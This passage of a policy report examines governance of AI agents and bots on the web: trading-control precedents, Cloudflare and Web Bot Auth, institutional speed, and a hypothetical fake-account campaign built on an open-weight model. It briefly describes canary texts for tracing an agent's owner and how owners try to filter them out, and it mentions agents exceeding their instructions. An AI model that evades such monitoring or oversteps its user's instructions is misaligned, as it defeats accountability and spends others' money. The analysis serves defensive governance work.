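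Knight agreed in 2013 to pay $12 million in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which nearly bankrupted the company. Investors had to rescue it within days of the loss, and a competitor took it over the next year. Other brokers therefore had a strong reason to check their own software, even apart from the threat of SEC penalties.

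Limits reduce such losses but don't eliminate them. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and that the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. They fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. The controls were poor, since they let $189 billion of the mistaken order through, but they still stopped more than half of it automatically.

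### Which conditions hold on the open web

Having few entry points makes control possible, but the companies that run them also need a reason to refuse profitable customers. Ticketmaster dominated its market, and a small number of phone companies carried most of the illegal calls in one analysis, yet abuse continued in both cases. Ticketmaster's alleged records of its brokers suggest that knowing the operator is not enough either. Card networks and banks also earned fees from spam, until complaints from companies such as Microsoft made the business not worth keeping.

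The open web has no single entry point comparable to a stock exchange. A bot that reads pages can come from any connection and visit millions of websites, each with its own defences. Cloudflare is the nearest equivalent to Gmail, because it can apply what it learns about a bot on one website to many others. Purchases are easier to control, because card networks and banks can enforce spending limits much as a broker does.

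A website knows who operates a bot only if the operator chooses to identify itself or a supplier has checked it. An exchange can reject every order from a stranger because investors can trade through a broker instead, but an airline that rejected every visitor it couldn't identify would turn away most of its customers. Email is a better model for websites. Gmail accepts messages from strangers but gives them little trust at first, much as some platforms restrict new accounts. This works less well against bots that only read, because a website can't take back a page once a bot has copied it.

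Websites differ in whether they lose money when bots get through. An airline loses money when bots hold seats without paying for them, but a social network may gain from fake accounts, and a ticket seller may gain from touts. If a platform gains from bots, better detection will achieve little unless a law or a large customer penalizes it for ignoring what it detects.

AI companies are best placed to copy the trading rules, because they know which agents they run and can stop them. When the traveller asks for one seat, the company's software could refuse to send a second payment, which is the same kind of check that Knight needed. But Knight was risking its own money, while an agent that books two seats spends the traveller's. Unless the company has to refund her, it has much less reason than a broker to build the check.

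## Which institutions would need to act, and can they act fast enough?

Companies can act fast enough to limit much of what bots do, but they answer mainly to their owners and paying customers. Legislatures and courts answer to the public, but by the time they decide, the bots have usually changed. No single institution can do everything from recognising a bot to penalising its operator.

### Who holds which power

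| Institution | What it can do that others can't | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | Agree on a format that any bot and any website can use | Their participants, many of whom work for the companies affected |
| Network companies such as Cloudflare | Apply one judgement of a bot to millions of websites | Customers and shareholders |
| Browser and phone makers | Vouch for a device, and show its owner what she is approving | Customers, shareholders and competition authorities |
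| Platforms | Compare all the accounts on their own service | Users, advertisers and shareholders |
| AI developers | Read an agent's instructions and stop its model | Customers and investors, and regulators in some places |
| Issuers of identity | Count each person once | A government, or the issuer's owners |
| Payment networks and phone carriers | Refuse a purchase or a phone number | Banks, customers and industry regulators |
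| Regulators and courts | Force the others to hand over records or pay | Legislatures and higher courts |

A standards body can't make anyone use its standard, and the standard may leave out the hardest part. The Web Bot Auth draft lets an airline check that a request came from TravelBot. But Meunier and Major define no way for website operators to share their assessments of a bot. If TravelBot's agents flood one airline with searches, the standard gives that airline no way to warn others.

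A network company can fill this gap because it sees the same bot at many websites. In November 2026 Cloudflare also gave its customers a "Hashed User ID", which lets a website act against one user of a shared agent. If 10,000 people use a shopping agent that runs on its maker's servers and one of them is a thief, a shop without this ID sees only the agent and has to block everyone or no one. With the ID, the shop can block the thief's account alone (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The thief could presumably open another account with the agent's maker, so the tool depends on how carefully that company checks new customers. Cloudflare's weakness is that its money comes from websites rather than their visitors, so it has more reason to listen to a shop that let in a bot than to a person Cloudflare blocked by mistake.

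Browser and phone makers control the screen on which a person approves an agent's action. If an agent tries to pay £190 for a fare, the phone can show the real price even if a dishonest website showed the agent a different one. But Google and Apple also have their own products to promote, and could make approval easier for their own agents than for a competitor's.

Platforms and AI developers have the best information about accounts and agents, but they don't always use it, as OpenAI's late discoveries and the allegations against Ticketmaster suggest. Payment networks can connect a cardholder's identity to an agent's purchase, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, but they have no payment to refuse when a bot reads a page or posts a comment. Phone carriers earn money from the traffic they would have to block.

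Only regulators and courts can make an unwilling company act, but they depend on the other institutions for evidence and often learn of a problem last.

### A campaign with no AI company behind it

Suppose a British airport secretly pays a public relations firm abroad to make a rival British airport's new runway look unpopular. The firm rents servers in a third country and uses them to run an open-weight model that writes posts for 500 accounts on an American discussion site.

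Nobody has a reason to object when the firm downloads the model. The website that hosts the files records the download, and the model's maker is not involved after that.

The company that rents out the servers could end the campaign in minutes by switching them off, and it knows whose card pays for them. But it doesn't normally look at what its customers run. Someone would have to show it that the fake accounts are using its machines, and the firm behind the accounts hides this by sending its traffic through household connections. The proxy service that sells those connections knows where the traffic comes from and where it goes, but it has a financial reason to protect the firm, which is its customer.

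At the price estimated earlier for a tout's accounts, the firm pays about $550 for all 500, each of which needs a phone code. A phone carrier could notice and cancel a SIM card that receives codes from dozens of platforms but never makes a call. But the carrier doesn't know what the accounts are for, and the discussion site doesn't know that its new members' numbers all came from the same rack of SIM cards. Either could recognise the operation sooner with the other's information, but privacy law may limit what they can share.

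Once the accounts start posting, the discussion site can see that they joined in the same week and keep appearing in the same arguments. It can close all 500 without anyone's permission. No other institution can end the campaign using only its own evidence. But the firm can open 500 new accounts for another $550, and the site doesn't know whom to sue.

If the firm had used a model from a company such as OpenAI, the site might have been able to find out. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, where a suspicious agent will read it. The AI company then searches its records for the canary to identify the customer whose agent read it. In tests on real agents, canaries made of particular words worked almost every time if the agent's owner wasn't trying to avoid detection. For owners who were, the paper uses canaries that depend on a passage's meaning.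 These survive paraphrasing, and filtering them out makes the agent worse at its job. Neither kind of canary helps here, because the only records of what the model read are on servers the firm controls.

Investigators would have to trace the posts back to the firm in four steps. They would use the discussion site's logs to find the household connections, the proxy service's records to find the servers, the server company's records to find a payment, and a bank's records to find the firm. Each company may be in a different country and may have deleted its records by the time a request arrives. If each step has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, investigators have a 41% chance of finding the firm. If each has a 60% chance, theirs falls to 13%. The police may not even start, because in many countries fake accounts break the site's rules but are not in themselves a crime.

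The airport that paid for the campaign is easier to reach. It is in Britain, it had an obvious motive, and its accounts contain an invoice. An employee of the firm or the airport might talk, and a British court could then order the airport to produce its records. This would take months, and the council may have voted on the runway by then.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that no intermediary can monitor an agent that someone runs on their own machines. They suggest that the people and companies who deal with such agents report incidents, but do not say which organisation should respond. In this campaign, that organisation would need to be able to match the discussion site's report with the phone carrier's. Neither Britain nor the United States has set up such an organisation for fake accounts.

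### How fast each institution can move

In May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington. It reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch, though it had got both right once in earlier tests. Two years later, the Ninth Circuit was deciding whether agents could shop on Amazon.

Test scores have risen quickly too. *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in April 2025, lists scores on the original WebArena test of 14.41% for the best agent and 78.24% for people. It presents these as current as of December 2024, but the agent's score dates from the test's release in 2023. In 2026 the NorthCUA models from the first section scored around 70% on the revised version.

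The guide also cites research finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, tasks become 2^(*T*/7) times as long in *T* months. The table compares this growth with the time four measures took.

| Measure | Start | Effect | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's controls on agents | Offered to all customers on July 1, 2026 | On by default for new domains from September 15, 2026 | 2.5 months | 1.3 times |
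| Appeal ruling on Perplexity's agent | Lawsuit in November 2025 | August 4, 2026 | 9 months | 2.4 times |
| Web Bot Auth | Proposal in May 2025 | Still a draft | 19 months so far | More than 6 times |
| EU duty to disclose chatbots | Proposal in April 2021 | August 2, 2026 | 63 months | About 500 times |

The last column is only illustrative. The research measured mostly software tasks, and an agent that can work for twice as long isn't twice as dangerous. Still, the order is probably typical. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced separate controls for search, agent and training bots to every customer at once, which the company could do without anyone's vote.

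Standards can have an effect before anyone approves them. Visa and Mastercard have already built on Web Bot Auth, a draft standard. So have Block, whose open-source agent Goose runs on a user's own computer, and Browserbase, which supplies browsers to AI companies (Cloudflare's *The age of agents*). Building on a draft saves time but makes its mistakes harder to correct.

Security fixes for the internet can take many years to spread. In 2008 an internet provider in Pakistan tried to block YouTube there and accidentally took it offline worldwide, because other networks accepted its false claim to offer a route to the site. Chan and colleagues note that network operators have been slow to adopt a version of the routing system that checks such claims, partly because it brings little benefit until many others use it. Email signatures that verify the sender's domain spread slowly for a similar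 reason. The IETF published the DKIM standard for them in 2007, and Gmail began requiring bulk senders to use it in 2024.

Laws can also go unused after they take effect. The first cases under the BOTS Act came more than four years after Congress passed it. Governments can't count on forecasts to give them time to prepare, either. Bots overtook people more than a year before Cloudflare had forecast, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*.

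A law can take years to pass and still be current. The European Commission proposed the duty to disclose chatbots 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the duty still makes sense because it specifies what people must be told and leaves the method open. The two American bills on stealth bots would require an accurate user-agent string, which signed requests could replace within a few years. Legislatures would do better to require a result, such as a reliable way for a website to learn who runs a bot, and let a regulator update the list of accepted methods.

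The institutions' different speeds can also be useful. A network company can suspend a bot within minutes, a reviewer can check the decision within days, and a court can settle the principle within a year or two. But this works only if the bot's operator has a way to reach the reviewer, and nobody is currently required to provide one.

### Proposals for dividing the work

In *Governing AI Agents*, law professor Noam Kolt (2026) applies principal-agent theory to AI agents. Economists use the theory to study what goes wrong when one person (the principal) gives work to another (the agent) who knows more about the job and may have other interests. Kolt finds the same problems with AI agents. The traveller can't see everything her agent does. Her instruction to stay under £150 doesn't settle whether it may open a second account. The company that made the agent might profit from steering her to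 a particular airline. The agent may also hand part of the job to other agents she has never heard of.

Employers deal with such problems through pay, supervision and penalties, and Kolt argues that all three work badly on AI. An agent doesn't want a bonus or fear prison. Programming it to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that a bonus is supposed to remove. Many of its failures come from incompetence, which no incentive will fix. It may also act too fast for a person to follow, and if people have to watch every step, they gain little from using it. Other AI systems could monitor it, but they may fail in the same ways.

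Kolt therefore wants the law to act on the people and companies around the agent, under three principles. The first, inclusivity, means that an agent should take account of people other than its user. For example, an agent that holds ten seats while it compares prices may get its user a good deal, but other passengers can't book those seats. The second, visibility, means that outsiders can find out what agents are doing. Here Kolt draws on *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

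The third principle is liability, which Kolt suggests placing on whoever could have prevented the harm and has the money to repair it. If an update makes an agent book every flight twice, the company that wrote the update should pay, because the traveller could neither foresee the fault nor fix it. If she told the agent to hold seats she never meant to buy, she bears more of the blame. This is better than asking only who controlled the agent, because under the ordinary law of agency a principal with less control is less likely to be liable, so a company could reduce its risk by supervising its agents less.

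Kolt also sees a danger in holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones. OpenAI or Google might then avoid making an agent specialised in travel, and leave that market to smaller companies with less money for safety.

Liability does little against the public relations firm in the runway campaign, because a victim can't sue an operator nobody can find. It would work better for the honest agent that exceeds its instructions, because everyone involved can be identified and found.

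Chan and colleagues focus on "agent infrastructure", the shared systems outside an agent that influence what it can do. They compare training an AI model to teaching someone to drive, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights and speed cameras that roads also need. This infrastructure has three functions: connecting an agent's actions to someone who can answer for them, shaping how the agent deals with others, and detecting and repairing harm.

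Some kinds of infrastructure need more organisations to take part than others. An identifier for agents is useless until websites recognise it, but a tool that lets users review or undo an agent's actions helps even if only one company offers it. An airline could decide tomorrow to let customers cancel an agent's booking free of charge within a day of making it. Demand would then be harder for the airline to predict, and the agent's maker would have less reason to prevent wrong bookings if the airline paid for them. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance to limit such carelessness. For example, the agent's maker could pay the first £20 of each cancelled booking.

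Chan and colleagues expect companies to offer tools for reviewing an agent's actions, because people will prefer agents they can supervise. But a company might not let users restrict actions that earn it money, such as purchases or viewing advertisements. Companies may also hide incidents that would hurt their reputation. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, could persuade companies to share what they learn, but Chan and colleagues think holding anyone accountable will probably take government intervention.

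*AI Agent Governance* sorts proposals for governing AI agents into five groups. Alignment measures make agents follow their principals' intentions, control measures restrict or stop them, and visibility measures let people see what they do. The fourth group protects agents from attackers, and the fifth fits them into law and the economy. According to the guide, few people were working on any of these measures, and most of the proposals were untested ideas.

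Work on identifying agents has since moved much faster than work on dealing with the harm they do. Cloudflare, Google, Visa and Mastercard have put real effort into identification, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm is less mature. Commercial incentives probably explain much of the difference. Companies can sell identification to shops that want safe orders, but reversing mistakes and reporting incidents mostly costs them money. Governments could therefore leave much of identification to companies and use their limited time to require refunds and incident reports.

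### A few companies at the gate

Google holds more of the powers in the first table than almost any other company. It makes Chrome and Android, runs reCAPTCHA, offers AI agents and employs one of the Web Bot Auth draft's two authors. If Google and Cloudflare both distrusted a bot, its operator could lose access to much of the web without breaking a law or any website's rules.

In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) accepts that signed requests are the right long-term approach but objects that the design makes Cloudflare the "arbiter and on-ramp". He thinks this is good for Cloudflare's business and for reliability inside its network, but not for an open web.

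Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* warns of a future in which "a handful of stacks own discovery, identity, and payments", and argues for standards that anyone can implement. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* reports that the company also wants visitors to be able to prove how they behave "without proving identity". Cloudflare's defenders can also argue that each website's owner decides which visitors to admit, and that a small shop cannot judge thousands of bots by itself.

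Cloudflare argues that blocking agents won't remain practical once most traffic comes from them. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) therefore proposes a coalition to develop ways for agents to show whom they work for. Rijo reports that the coalition will take its work to standards bodies but hasn't named its members. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether anyone in it represents small websites or the people who use agents.

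Open standards help, but they don't prevent concentration of power. Anyone can send signed email, but Gmail still decides whether most recipients see it. Cloudflare has proposed letting anyone publish a registry of bots, and a website can use several registries at once, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. A group of universities could publish a list of research crawlers, and a newspaper could admit them even if Cloudflare didn't know about them. But the newspaper would have to know about the list and add it. Most owners of small websites will keep the default settings, so whoever chooses those settings has most of the power.

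A bot's reputation can also tie its operator to one company. Chan and colleagues point out that a restaurant can't move its profile from Yelp to Google. Since the Web Bot Auth draft has no way for one company to pass on its opinion of a bot to another, an operator with five good years on Cloudflare's network might have to start again with a competitor. A law could require large network companies to give each operator a copy of its record in a form that other companies accept. The EU already requires some large messaging services to work with smaller ones.

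A right of appeal would help people who run bots more than people whom websites mistake for bots. Suppose a network company judges 20,000 small bot operators and wrongly refuses 1% of them. It would have 200 appeals, which a few employees could handle. If it also wrongly stops 0.1% of 100 million daily visitors, it blocks 100,000 people a day. Most of them only want to read a page and won't file an appeal to do it, so they need another way in immediately.

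The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for the operators' appeals. When a platform suspends an account or removes a post, the person affected has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by software alone. If the complaint fails, she can go to an independent body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. A similar rule for network companies would have to limit how much they explain, since a tout could use a detailed explanation to disguise his bots better. The companies could give full reasons to operators who have proved their identity, and general ones to everyone else.

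Similarly, if there are several issuers of personhood credentials, people refused by one can apply to another. Websites can also reduce the need for credentials by not asking for them where little is at stake. Unlike ticket sellers, newspapers rarely have a good reason to count the people using their sites.

### What needs agreement across borders

Most of the measures that work need no treaty. An airline can limit fare searches from any country, and a payment network can apply its rules wherever people use its cards. Russia's law on registering accounts for others made Russian phone verification codes scarce without other countries' consent. The EU can impose legal obligations on foreign AI companies because they want to sell there.

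Countries do need to cooperate to gather evidence and punish offenders. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, lets police in one member country ask another to preserve computer records for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request. In the runway campaign, police could use this to save the proxy service's records before the service deletes them, but only if they were investigating a crime and the service was in a member country. Russia and China have not joined. To pursue fake-account campaigns together, countries would first have to agree on which campaigns are crimes, and some governments would want to make criticism of themselves a crime.

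Personhood credentials need a different kind of agreement. If a website accepts them from 100 governments, one dishonest government could invent a million citizens and give their credentials to its propagandists. The website can defend itself without a treaty, because it learns which government issued each credential even if it doesn't learn who holds it. It could limit the number of new accounts it admits from each issuer per day, or stop accepting credentials from an issuer whose holders cause unusual trouble. Honest citizens of that country would then lose access because of their government's actions.

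Controls on open-weight models would need the widest agreement. If the United States stopped its companies from releasing such models, the runway campaign could go ahead with China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban would also have to cover models that people have already downloaded, which no government can recall.

Governments have agreed on advice more easily than on rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists guidance that Singapore published in 2026, and guidance from Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Both are for organisations that want to use agents safely, so the public relations firm has no reason to read them. They can, however, spare an honest company from having to meet different expectations in each country.

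Poorer countries may have little say in any of these arrangements. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls for governments in the Global South to help decide what data about agents companies record, who can search it, and when agents may operate. Otherwise, it warns, "a few cloud hubs in the Global North" could end up governing agents alone. Kenya's government, for example, has far less chance than the US government or the EU of changing how Cloudflare's tools work, even though Kenyan shops that use Cloudflare get those tools on the same day as American ones.
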